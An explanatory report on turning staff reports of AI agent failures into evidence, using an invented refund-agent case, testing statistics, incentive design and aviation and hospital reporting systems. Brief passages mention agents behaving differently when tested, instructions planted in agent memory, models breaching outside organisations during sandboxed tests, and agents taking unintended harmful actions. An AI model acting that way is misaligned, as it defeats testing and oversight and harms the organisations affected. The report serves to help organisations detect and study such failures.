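IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* reports that 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior managers in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% (32% of the whole sample) changed an AI governance policy or framework in response.

The research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives in September 2026, according to Market Business News. They worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The survey counted data exposure, security breaches and bad decisions by AI systems as incidents, as well as agent failures, so the 80% isn't a failure rate for agents. IBM also benefits if executives worry about governance, because it sells AI technology and consulting.

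Market Business News points out that the other 60% may have retrained staff or changed software without changing a policy. An organisation can also rewrite its policy but leave the faulty permission in place. At the refund shop, the best repair is a change to the payment hold, which wouldn't count under IBM's question.

Formal responsibility doesn't guarantee action either. A board can receive every incident report and still have nobody assigned to carry out the repairs. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports that 98% of the executives had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who answers for an agent's bad outcomes, only 17% chose the chief information or technology officer, and that was the most common answer.

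To check whether their attention has any effect, directors could ask at each meeting for a list of overdue repairs, with the owner, original due date and reason for delay. If the same repair appears three times because it lacks funding, the board can fund it.

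## How does a report become evidence?

A staff report becomes evidence once somebody has checked it against the agent's records, measured how often the failure recurs, and given the result to the manager who decides what the agent may do. A single report can show that a failure is possible, but neither it nor a count of reports can show how common the failure is. Staff notice only some failures and report only some of those, so the organisation has to estimate how many go unreported.

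### From a clerk's note to a manager's decision

Suppose that a customer of the online shop returns a £15 kettle. She has also bought a £90 coat, which she is keeping. She writes "Please refund my return" without giving an order number, and the refund agent queues a payment of £90. A clerk spots the mistake during the one-day hold, corrects the amount and reports it. (The details and numbers are invented.)

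On the form, the clerk writes what she expected the agent to do, what it did, and how she noticed. The form has no question about the cause, which she has no way of knowing. She noticed because she had unpacked the kettle herself that morning, which is useful to know because another clerk would probably have approved the £90. Somebody replies the same day with a case number and the name of the engineer who will look into it.

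That afternoon the engineer copies the logs to storage that the agent can't alter. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what investigators need after an attack on an agent. Some of the text an agent works from may exist only briefly, so they recommend that organisations save all of it in a tamper-proof form, along with a full copy of any memory that the agent can rewrite. EU rules for high-risk AI systems call for at least six months of logs, but they warn that this may be too short if an attacker plants instructions a little at a time.

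The engineer then records the exact model version, the standing instructions, the permissions, and the settings that control how much the model's output varies. Ezell and colleagues also recommend that developers record the state of each tool before, during and after the failure. That record matters here because the order-lookup tool had listed the coat above the kettle.

The next day he runs the customer's exact message 50 times in the test environment. The agent picks the coat in six runs, or 12%, though with 50 runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%. He then changes one thing at a time. The agent makes no mistakes in 50 runs when the message includes an order number, and none when the kettle comes first in the list. The failure seems to happen only when the message is vague and a newer order is at the top.

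Now that he knows what to look for, he can search last month's refunds for the same pattern. About 400 were for customers who had several recent orders and gave no order number, and the agent chose the wrong order in 31 of them. Clerks had corrected 22 of these errors without telling anyone. The other nine customers received too much money. Because the shop allows no irreversible errors, the agent's owner pauses refunds of this kind.

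The engineer classifies the failure as partly contextual (a vague message and an unhelpful list) and partly an error of understanding. The label should be specific enough to suggest a repair. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which two self-driving car accidents caused similar injuries, but one followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Filing both as collisions would hide the difference in cause, which the engineer needs to know. At the shop, "wrong refund amount" would be too broad for the same reason, since it would put the kettle case in the same category as a typing error.

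The engineer repairs the agent by instructing it to ask the customer which order she means, and adds the case to the shop's permanent tests. Running the test once per version would probably miss the fault, because the unrepaired agent gets the case right 88% of the time. With 25 runs, the chance of catching it is about 96% (1 − 0.88²⁵). He varies the products and the wording so that an agent can't pass just by handling kettles correctly, and checks that the old configuration fails the new test.

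The head of customer service gets one page with the 31 errors, the nine overpayments, the repair and its test results. On Friday she lets the agent resume these refunds, but clerks must approve each one for a month. The written decision includes the clerk's case number, so the clerk can find out what her report changed. It also records who allowed what, which may matter legally. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects legal questions about autonomous agents to depend increasingly on how organisations establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence.

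### When the failure won't happen again

Suppose instead that the agent had chosen the kettle in all 50 runs. The log would still prove that it had queued a £90 refund for the wrong order, that it had permission to do so, and that no automatic check had flagged the refund. The shop could add a check that compares each refund with the returned item without learning why the agent had chosen the coat.

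The clean runs would suggest that the failure is rare, or that the test lacks some condition that was present in live use. Perhaps the lookup tool was slow that morning, or the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a failure can emerge from how components interact, even when each works as expected. Testing the components separately would miss such a failure.

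Runs without failures can be used to estimate an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. If the agent fails in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For more than about 30 runs, this rate is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

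| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 50 | About 6% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,500 | About 0.2% |

An engineer who closes the case after one successful run has therefore ruled out almost nothing. Even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, or about four wrong refunds a month among the 400. At that rate across all 20,000 of its monthly actions, the agent would make 200 errors, five times the shop's budget of 0.2%. The shop would need about 1,500 clean runs to show that the agent is within budget.

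The runs also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. To test the repair, the engineer could write 300 different messages and run each once. If he instead wrote 20 messages and ran each 15 times, he would still have 300 runs but would learn about only 20 messages. If the agent always handles a given message the same way, the upper bound on the failure rate for new messages would then be about 14%. Neither set of runs covers kinds of request the engineer didn't think to include.

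The shop should close a case like this as "not reproduced in 50 runs" rather than "user error". If another clerk reports something similar in March, the engineer can compare the two logs and may find the missing condition.

### What should the record contain?

Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 fields for reports of security incidents involving agents. The table lists them in plainer words and combines a few related ones.

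| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Message history | Everything the user and the agent wrote to each other |
| Reasoning | All the text the model produced while working through the task |
| Data provenance | The source and version of outside data, or a copy of it |
| Data reads and writes | All data the agent read and every change it made |
| Theoretical and effective autonomy | What the design let the agent do alone, and what it did alone this time |
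| Trust boundaries | Which parts of the system trust which others, and within what limits |
| Available tools and effective tool use | The tools within reach, with versions, and the exact calls and responses |
| Interaction with the operating system | Any action on the underlying computer |
| Agent identity | The identity the agent used for its permissions and tools |
| Delegation chain | Everyone, human or agent, who passed the task along |
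| Authentication tokens | The digital keys that gave the agent access |
| Defined and actual multi-agent architecture | The agents in the design, and the ones that ran |
| Orchestration protocols | The rules for coordinating those agents |
| Communication logs | All messages between agents |

A report is more useful if it distinguishes an agent's theoretical autonomy from its effective autonomy. In theory, a clerk can stop any of the shop's refunds during the hold. But if nobody looks at a refund before the hold ends, the agent has in effect paid it alone. A report that recorded only the clerk's power to stop refunds would overstate human control.

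The list is preliminary, and Pustozerova and colleagues did not test whether it helps investigators find causes. They designed it for attacks but think the description of the agent could also serve for other incidents. The list covers the agent far better than the people around it. It has no field for what the clerk meant the agent to do or which checks she normally makes, so the shop has to add those.

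Software should fill in nearly all the technical fields, because a clerk can't be expected to know what an orchestration protocol is and a form with 17 boxes would stop people from reporting near misses. A full record can cause harm if it leaks. An authentication token may work like a password, so the report should identify the token the agent used without including the token itself. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence an organisation keeps from the smaller amount it discloses. For standardised reports they prefer categories to free text, which protects privacy but would lose the detail about unpacking the kettle. The shop could keep the clerk's own words in a restricted file, partly because people may be less candid in a record with their name on it.

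Public accounts of agent failures usually lack basic information. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. The median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days.

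Manifold is a vendor that benefits if companies worry about what they can't see. Its figures also concern public disclosures. A company may know the root cause but leave it out for legal or security reasons, so internal investigations may be more thorough than the ledger suggests. Still, other companies can rarely learn much from a published incident. If nobody names the model version, they can't tell whether they are running the same one. And after 70 days, a company that keeps logs for only 30 can't check whether its own agent did the same thing.

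### Why can reports rise when failures fall?

The number of reports depends on how often the agent fails and also on what staff do about it:

reports = failures × share noticed × share of noticed failures reported

Suppose that in March the shop's agent fails 50 times. Clerks notice 40% of the failures and report a quarter of those, which gives 50 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 reports. In April the engineers improve the agent and the manager shortens the reporting form. The agent fails 40 times, and clerks notice 50% of the failures and report 60% of those, which gives 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 reports. Reports more than double even though failures fall by a fifth.

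A director who saw only the reports would think the agent was getting worse, and might restrict it or ask the team what had gone wrong. Either response could teach the clerks to report less. Mistaking a falling count for success is probably more dangerous, because nobody investigates it.

Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to send voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The FAA, which funds the system, considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards. It generally advises against using them to work out trends or how common different events are, because people report only some of what happens. It also warns that most reports go unverified, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. An AI agent's log can similarly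 correct a clerk's memory of the amount or the time.

The best-known evidence that reports reflect a team's openness comes from Amy Edmondson's 1996 hospital study, which led to her work on psychological safety. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her paper. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors through daily chart checks, daily unit visits and confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

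Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher detected error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the eight units at work and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected error rate, with one clear exception.

Several details support the idea that the better-led units were more willing to report. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but a statistically insignificant 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. Unpreventable drug reactions showed no relationship with leadership, and adjusting for how ill the patients were made the main result slightly stronger.

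Still, the study covered only eight units, and 45% of the staff didn't return the survey. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so her data can't show that the open units were safer. But the data are a good reason not to rank teams by the number of failures they report.

### How many failures did nobody report?

Organisations can check reports against a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. The inspector general of the US health department did this for hospitals. Reviewers examined the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 cases of harm, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). They later surveyed the hospitals about 266 of these cases. The hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of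 them, and it was unclear whether the systems had captured another 16%.

Staff fail to record harm for reasons other than fear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often hadn't considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it wasn't standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements. In 2012, the inspector general had found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, according to TechTarget.

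Voluntary reports alone seem to find far less than record searches do. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review which concluded that voluntary reports catch about 4% of the adverse events found by searching patient records for warning signs. But high reporting rates are possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten other sources supplement the main one, and a bird strike is harder to mistake for normal operation than an AI agent's wrong refund, which can look exactly like a correct one.

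An audit of the shop's agent log can miss failures too. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* warns that staff reports may contain events that reviewers didn't find in the patient records. The shop can estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between the audit and the reports. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

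Suppose clerks report 40 failures in a quarter. Auditors who haven't seen the reports examine a random part of the log and find 50 failures, ten of which the clerks had reported. So the clerks had reported 20% of the failures in the audit. If that share holds for all failures, the total is 40 / 0.2 = 200. Together, the clerks and auditors found 80 different failures (40 + 50 − 10), which leaves about 120 undiscovered.

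The estimate is rough because the overlap is only ten. The Chapman adjustment, a standard correction for small samples, lowers it to 189, with a plausible range of about 110 to 270. The reporting rate could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 37%. Even that wide range is enough to show that a director is wrong if she believes staff report nearly everything.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that used the method, lists its conditions. Both sources must use the same definition of a case and cover the same population, period and place, and records matched between them must describe the same case. If the auditors missed two matches between the reported failures and their own findings, the overlap would drop to eight and the estimate would rise to 250.

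The sources must also be independent, meaning that the audit is as likely to find a failure that staff have reported as one they haven't. This is the condition most likely to fail. Clerks and auditors will both notice a £9,000 refund for a kettle, and both may miss a refund that is £2 too high. Obvious failures then make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose that, besides the 200, there were 100 failures that nobody noticed because clerks and auditors had misread the refund policy in the same way. The shop would get the same counts and the same estimate of 200, but the true total would be 300 and the true reporting rate 13%.

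The estimate could also be too high. If clerks mostly report problems that they hear about by phone, and the log holds no trace of them, the overlap will be too small. For ordinary errors like wrong refunds, though, obviousness probably matters more, so 200 is probably an underestimate. Choosing log entries at random helps because it stops the auditors from favouring cases that already look suspicious.

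A random audit is a poor way to find rare, serious failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests meant to be cut off from the internet. The company found the cases by auditing more than 140,000 cybersecurity tests, and some dated back to April, according to Lumenova AI (2026), a vendor's blog. A random sample of 1,000 tests would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Automated searches can cover a whole log, but somebody has to know what to search for. At the shop, nobody knew until a clerk mentioned a kettle.

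## How should failure reports count in pay and promotion?

Employees who report agent failures should get credit at their next appraisal, mainly for helping to explain and repair what went wrong. Managers should get no reward for a low number of reports. Paying cash for each report is a bad idea in most workplaces, because staff can easily make an agent fail and then claim the money. The evidence comes mostly from building sites, hospitals and software security, so applying it to agents involves some guesswork.

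### Penalties that nobody intends

Suppose the online shop wants its refund agent to handle 80% of refunds by Christmas, and the operations director will get a bonus if it does. Each clerk's appraisal records how many refunds they approve and how much of their work goes through the agent. In November a clerk notices that the agent mishandles exchanges. She spends half an hour reporting the problem, so she approves 50 fewer refunds at the target rate of 100 an hour. She then does exchanges by hand, which lowers her recorded use of the agent. The engineers postpone the agent's next expansion while they investigate, and the director misses her bonus.

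The clerk will get a slightly worse appraisal. A rule against retaliation wouldn't help her, because her manager has only applied the usual formula.

In GoTo's survey, 47% of employees had reviews that consider AI use, but the survey doesn't separate how well they use the tools from how often. A manager who considers how well someone uses AI might give credit for catching its mistakes, while one who considers only how often will favour a colleague who notices none. The survey also found that 42% would rather risk mistakes with AI than look slow or replaceable, and that 43% had used AI output they suspected was poor or wrong. An appraisal like the clerk's would give those 43% little reason to mention their doubts.

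Injured nurses interviewed for *The Experiences and Perceptions of Organizational Support Among Chinese Nurses* described a similar penalty. Sick leave reduced their bonuses, even though their hospitals had no explicit policy of punishing injured staff. One nurse said that 15 days of sick leave ruled her out of year-end awards and promotion.

### What a failure suggests about the employee

Even without formal targets, employers have to decide whom to promote, and they will use whatever they know. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first published in 1982). In his model, employers don't know how able a manager is, so they estimate it from past results and set future pay accordingly. The manager therefore has a reason to improve today's results even without a bonus. Employers allow for this, but a manager who stopped trying would look less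 able than he is. The manager in the model improves his results by working harder, which is useful to the employer, but hiding failures would also make his results look better without doing the employer any good.

Suppose half the shop's clerks are skilled at using the agent. The agent fails in 20% of months for a skilled clerk and in 40% of months for an unskilled one. A manager who hears of a failure should lower her estimate of the chance that the clerk is skilled from 50% to 33%, which is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4). She can then promote somebody else and still keep a promise not to punish anyone. If every clerk hides failures, she learns nothing from silence and her estimate stays at 50%. Clerks are better off with that estimate than with 33%, so they will keep quiet even if she knows they all do.

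The result changes if skilled clerks are also better at noticing failures. Suppose they notice 80% of their failures and other clerks notice 30%. If everyone is honest, a skilled clerk files a report in 16% of months and another clerk in 12%, so a report should raise the manager's estimate of the chance that the clerk is skilled to 57%. These numbers are invented, but managers have to decide whether a report is evidence that the clerk caused a failure or spotted one. With agents, it is often better evidence of spotting one, because the same request can work on one run and fail on the next.

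Managers may also judge reports by their own opinions. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considered a boss who can judge a subordinate's findings only by comparing them with what she already believes. The subordinate then gains by guessing her opinion and repeating it. Stronger performance incentives make this worse, so a firm may prefer weaker ones to get more honest information. At the shop, a director who chose the agent and thinks it handles exchanges well may take the clerk's report as a sign of poor judgement. An engineer can check the report against the log and repeated runs, which is a better test than the director's opinion.

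### Bonuses for having few accidents

Some employers have paid people for low accident counts, which is close to paying a manager for few agent failures. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, surveyed manufacturers in 2010. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimates that 22% of manufacturers had bonuses or prizes for low injury rates, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as pointing out hazards.

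Such bonuses can lead to fraud. Walter Cardin was safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor at three Tennessee Valley Authority nuclear plants. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), he failed to record more than 80 injuries properly, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and his company collected over $2.5 million in safety bonuses. The company later paid back twice that amount, and Cardin went to prison for 78 months. Many of the injured had evidently told somebody, because their medical records contradicted Cardin, who did the counting and produced the false figures.

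The evidence that ordinary bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries is weaker than one might expect. In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) anonymously surveyed 1,020 apprentices, 85% of those they approached. The apprentices estimated how often people on their current site reported injuries. The ratios below compare sites with a given practice to sites without it, so 0.51 means that regular reporting was about half as common at sites with the practice.

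| Practice on the site | Ratio for regular reporting | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline for injured workers | 0.51 | 0.34–0.78 |
| Discipline for not reporting an injury | 1.04 | 0.87–1.24 |
| Rewards to individuals for no injury | 1.23 | 1.04–1.46 |
| Rewards to groups for few injuries | 1.26 | 1.03–1.53 |
| Rewards to supervisors for few injuries | 1.00 | 0.75–1.33 |

Reporting was more common on sites with rewards for workers, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. This doesn't show that the rewards helped, because those sites were also more likely to coach workers on safety and may have been better run. The apprentices could also only guess at injuries their co-workers had hidden. One carpenter recalled the advice, "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days", while another thought prizes made people more careful. The result for discipline is more striking, though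 it is based on only 70 apprentices.

GAO found only two studies of how bonuses affect reporting, and neither found a relationship, although experts suspected one. A study of three industrial facilities, *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), concluded that incentives had an "indirect, but significant" negative influence on reporting. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year, yet 30% had lost time or needed restrictions on their work because of one. That suggests at least five in six of these more serious cases went unreported. But the study had no comparison group, and workers gave other reasons for not reporting, such as fear of reprisal and managers who had ignored earlier reports.

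So punishing injured workers is more clearly linked to underreporting than rewarding uninjured ones is. I would still expect a bonus for having few agent failures to discourage reporting more than these results imply, because a wrong refund is much easier to hide than a broken arm. A team bonus also adds pressure from colleagues. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* describes a Swedish scheme in which a group with 30 cars started the year with 6,000 kronor for a party or trip, and lost 100 or 200 for each accident its drivers caused. The scheme produced peer pressure even though an accident cost each driver no more than about seven kronor.

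The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US safety regulator, used to treat bonuses tied to the number of recorded injuries as prohibited, according to OSHA Law Blog's *OSHA Clarifies Agency's Position on Drug Testing and Safety Incentive Policies* (2018). Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, told the agency's regional offices that employers may now use them if they take adequate precautions to keep staff free to report. A statement that nobody will face retaliation may not be enough, particularly when an employee who reports will lose a large reward. Stille suggests that employers also reward people who identify hazards, train staff in their right to report, and measure how willing staff are to report. Rewards for reporting near misses are always allowed.

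These rules cover injuries and illnesses at work, so they don't normally apply to a wrong refund, but the point about large rewards still applies. If a report would lose the operations director £5,000 and earn the clerk a certificate, the certificate won't offset the director's incentive to discourage the report.

### Hospitals that reward "good catches"

In 2003 the University of Texas set up an anonymous system for reporting near misses at its health institutions. It received 175 reports in two and a half years (Kearns, 2010). *26,000 Close Call Reports*, by Simmons, Mick and colleagues, describes how the university's M.D. Anderson Cancer Center then turned reporting into a baseball contest. Nursing units became teams and near misses became "good catches". Each report earned a point, and the team with the most points in its division won a pizza party. Between December 2005 and July 2007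 the system received 25,921 reports, or roughly 1,300 a month, compared with six a month before.

The pizza contest probably increased reporting, because reports surged each time a new season began or new teams joined. But there was no control group, and the contest can't account for all of the increase. The hospital also trained staff, introduced a safety report at the end of each shift, sent executives to visit units and published weekly news of what it was doing about the reports.

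Reports carried a code for the unit but not the nurse's name, so a team could win points while its members stayed anonymous. This is worth copying. An agent's log may identify the clerk anyway, but the shop could at least keep names off the scoreboard.

The contest also had drawbacks. Some teams asked why units that fixed problems without reporting them got no reward, and organisers had to explain why a fix alone wasn't enough. Simmons and colleagues call the number of reports "daunting" and admit that few organisations could respond to each one equally. At 15 minutes each, 1,300 reports a month would take 325 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Even without prizes, encouraging reports can bring in unnecessary ones. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model* found that training hospital staff to recognise adverse events led to more reports but also to "extensive nonessential reporting".

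Rewards for catching errors may also crowd out discussion of errors that nobody caught. Radiologists in Leeds held regular meetings to learn from mistakes, and began to accept "good spots", cases in which somebody had avoided a difficult error. *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?* reports that the person responsible was named, praised and given a bottle of craft beer or another small gift. Over five years good spots became more common while the total number of cases stayed fairly stable, so they took the place of some of the mistakes discussed. At the shop, a clerk who stops a wrong refund is easier to praise than one who approved it, but the shop needs reports from both and should credit both equally.

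Johns Hopkins Hospital tied its awards more closely to repairs. *Patient safety reporting systems* (2012), by Herzer and colleagues, describes a surgical unit that combined good-catch awards with a team from several professions that worked to improve care. They say a common weakness of voluntary systems is that hospitals don't reliably tell staff what an investigation found.

There is still little evidence on hospital awards. A Veterans Affairs team in Connecticut reported in MDedge that it found a "dearth of evidence" before starting its own awards. In *Promote a Culture of Safety with Good Catch Reports*, Wallace, Mamrol and Finley recommend rewarding staff and show that Pennsylvania's ratio of good catches to serious events rose from 5.6 in 2005 to 10.3 in 2016. That ratio would rise if staff reported more near misses, but also if serious events became rarer or were reported less often.

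### Paying for each fault

Many software companies pay outsiders who find security faults. These schemes, known as bug bounties, usually pay only the first person to report a fault, and pay more for more serious ones. This deals with duplicates fairly well, but somebody still has to read every report.

The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that reading security reports had become a serious burden. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's submissions described real vulnerabilities and about 20% were worthless AI-generated text. The project stopped paying bounties for them at the end of January 2026. Employees paid for each agent failure they report could also use a chatbot to write dozens of plausible reports.

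Employees can cause the failures they are paid to report more easily than most bounty hunters can. A clerk who knows that vague requests confuse the refund agent can write one to earn £10, while an outsider can't easily put a fault into curl in order to find it. Honest clerks could also collect repeatedly for the same fault. The wrong-order fault behind the kettle refund produced 31 errors in a month, so the shop would owe £310 unless it rejected duplicates. Rejecting them would give clerks less reason to report the repeat cases that show how common a fault is.

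### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it encourages | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | Reports from people who would speak up anyway | There is nothing to claim, but staff can stay quiet at no cost |
| Thanks and feedback | Reports of near misses, and reports from people who aren't sure | Filing whatever seems likely to please the manager |
| Credit for diagnosis and repair | Detailed accounts and help with testing | Holding a report back until a fix is ready, or claiming a colleague's work |
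| Cash per report | Many reports, quickly | Duplicate, trivial or manufactured failures |

The shop should thank everyone who reports, tell them what happened, and give credit at appraisal for helping to diagnose and repair the fault. The clerk who reported the kettle refund should get that credit even though she didn't know the cause. Credit should count from the date of the report so that nobody gains by waiting for a solution. The shop should also stop its formula from penalising her, by counting time spent on reports as work done and leaving exchanges out of the adoption target until the fault is fixed.

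Small rewards are best suited to near misses, where the main obstacle to reporting is effort. In the earlier model of an employee's decision, a reward worth just over 1 would persuade an employee to report the near miss, but the frightened employee in the starting case would need a reward worth more than 16.

None of the studies above tested these rewards on staff who supervise AI agents. Cash rewards have sometimes been used with AI models, as when Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 in 2024 for a general method of getting round its models' safeguards. But those outsiders didn't risk disappointing a manager or losing a promotion. For internal reports of agent failures, the table therefore gives only predictions. An employer with enough teams could test them by randomly assigning the reward designs to teams and comparing how many planted faults each group reports.

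### Judging managers by the gap

A manager whose bonus depends on a low count of reported failures gains when staff don't report them. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, warns that simple counts of reports mislead hospital leaders too. The shop can get a better measure from its random audit of the agent's log, by comparing the failures auditors find with those staff had already reported.

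Suppose auditors find 50 failures in the clothing team's refunds, of which clerks had reported 10, and 40 in the kitchenware team's, of which clerks had reported 30. If the shop rewards managers for low numbers of reports, the clothing manager does better, although her team had more failures and reported only a fifth of them. If it looks at the difference between failures found and failures reported, she has to explain 40 unreported failures and the kitchenware manager 10.

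With only 50 audited failures, the clothing team's true reporting rate could be from about 11% to 33%. That is too imprecise for ranking managers or calculating a bonus, but good enough for a conversation about why clerks aren't reporting. A gap that stays large for several quarters should count against a manager who has done nothing about it.

Managers could game this measure too. If they learned which refunds the auditors had chosen, they could get clerks to file late reports on them, so the shop should keep the sample secret and count only reports filed before the audit. They might argue that a disputed refund was never a failure, so the finance department should define what counts as one. They might also threaten clerks who don't report. In the survey by Lipscomb and colleagues, reporting was about as common on sites with rules threatening people who didn't report as on sites without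 them.

Between audits, a senior manager can check about 50 recent refunds from any team that suddenly stops reporting failures. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion article, also recommends looking closely at such gaps in reporting while AI use is growing.

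## What makes a promise of protection believable?

Staff are more likely to believe a promise of protection if the person who receives their report can't punish them, and if the employer has written down beforehand which failures the promise excludes. The report should stay confidential, and staff should be able to see what came of it. It helps most if the employer has already kept its word when punishing somebody would have been easier. Aviation has two reporting systems with most of these features. But an employer can't promise that staff won't be prosecuted. In 2022 an American jury convicted a nurse over a fatal medication error that she had reported herself.

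### Why a manager's word is weak

The operations director at the online shop can sincerely promise in January that nobody will suffer for reporting an agent failure. The promise is easy to keep until somebody reports an expensive failure. Suppose a clerk admits in June to starting a run in which the refund agent paid £60,000 to the wrong customers. The board wants to know who was responsible, and the director could give it an answer by disciplining the clerk. That would discourage future reports, but she wouldn't notice for months. Clerks can foresee this in January, so even a sincere promise may not convince them.

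The earlier model of an employee's decision, which uses invented numbers, gives a rough idea of how much trust a promise needs. The frightened employee started with a 30% chance of blame and would report if it fell below 14%. If a kept promise removes all blame, the employee will report if they think the employer is slightly more than 50% likely to keep it. If the failure is serious enough to double the career loss, and blame would be 90% likely without a promise, the employee has to think the employer is about 87% likely to keep it. Staff therefore need the most trust when a failure is serious, which is also when the director has the most reason to break her promise.

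A strong promise makes it harder for the person who made it to change her mind. If the shop has written down which failures the promise excludes, she can't decide afterwards that this one was too serious to count. If the clerk reported to somebody who keeps names secret and can't discipline anyone, the person who made the promise may not know whom to punish. When staff see that reports lead to repairs, they can also see that the shop has something to lose by punishing a reporter. A record of kept promises needs to include at least one case where the promise was hard to keep. If the shop has only thanked ten clerks for spotting misspelt names, their colleagues learn very little about what would happen after a £60,000 mistake.

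For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents. Twelve said their organisation had a reporting system that people used only for serious incidents. One said that even when managers promise not to blame anyone, staff can't be sure that nothing will happen. Another described a colleague who wasn't wearing goggles when vials of HIV burst and drops got into their eyes. The colleague hesitated to tell even the supervisor for fear of a scolding, which shows that fear of blame can make someone hesitate even when their own health is at risk. The paper can't show how common such fear is, because the interviewees came from Vijayan's own network and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

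### How NASA keeps pilots' names from the regulator

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

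The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it soon decided that the programme would work much better if somebody else received the reports. NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

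1. The reporter fills in a form. A strip at the top holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to the reporter. It keeps no copy.
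5. NASA destroys the original report. Edited versions of selected reports go into a public database.

Removing a name from a report is easy, but a date, a small airport and an unusual aircraft could together still identify the crew. NASA (2021) says that analysts need operational expertise to decide, case by case, which details to cut without losing the safety lesson.

The FAA may still learn about a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) therefore adds a second protection. The agency may record a finding of violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a certificate if the person meets all of these conditions:

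- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that a pilot filed a report. Suppose she climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake and files a report that evening. Three months later, the FAA contacts her after finding the deviation in radar records. She produces the strip and keeps her licence, although a finding of violation would stop her from using the waiver again for five years.

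A report therefore works as a kind of insurance, and pilots have a selfish reason to file one. In the earlier model, removing all blame reduces the employee's loss for reporting from 31 to 1, while the loss for staying silent remains 15.

The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still on it. NASA also sends accident reports, with names, to the FAA and the accident investigators. Anyone can read this rule before deciding whether to report.

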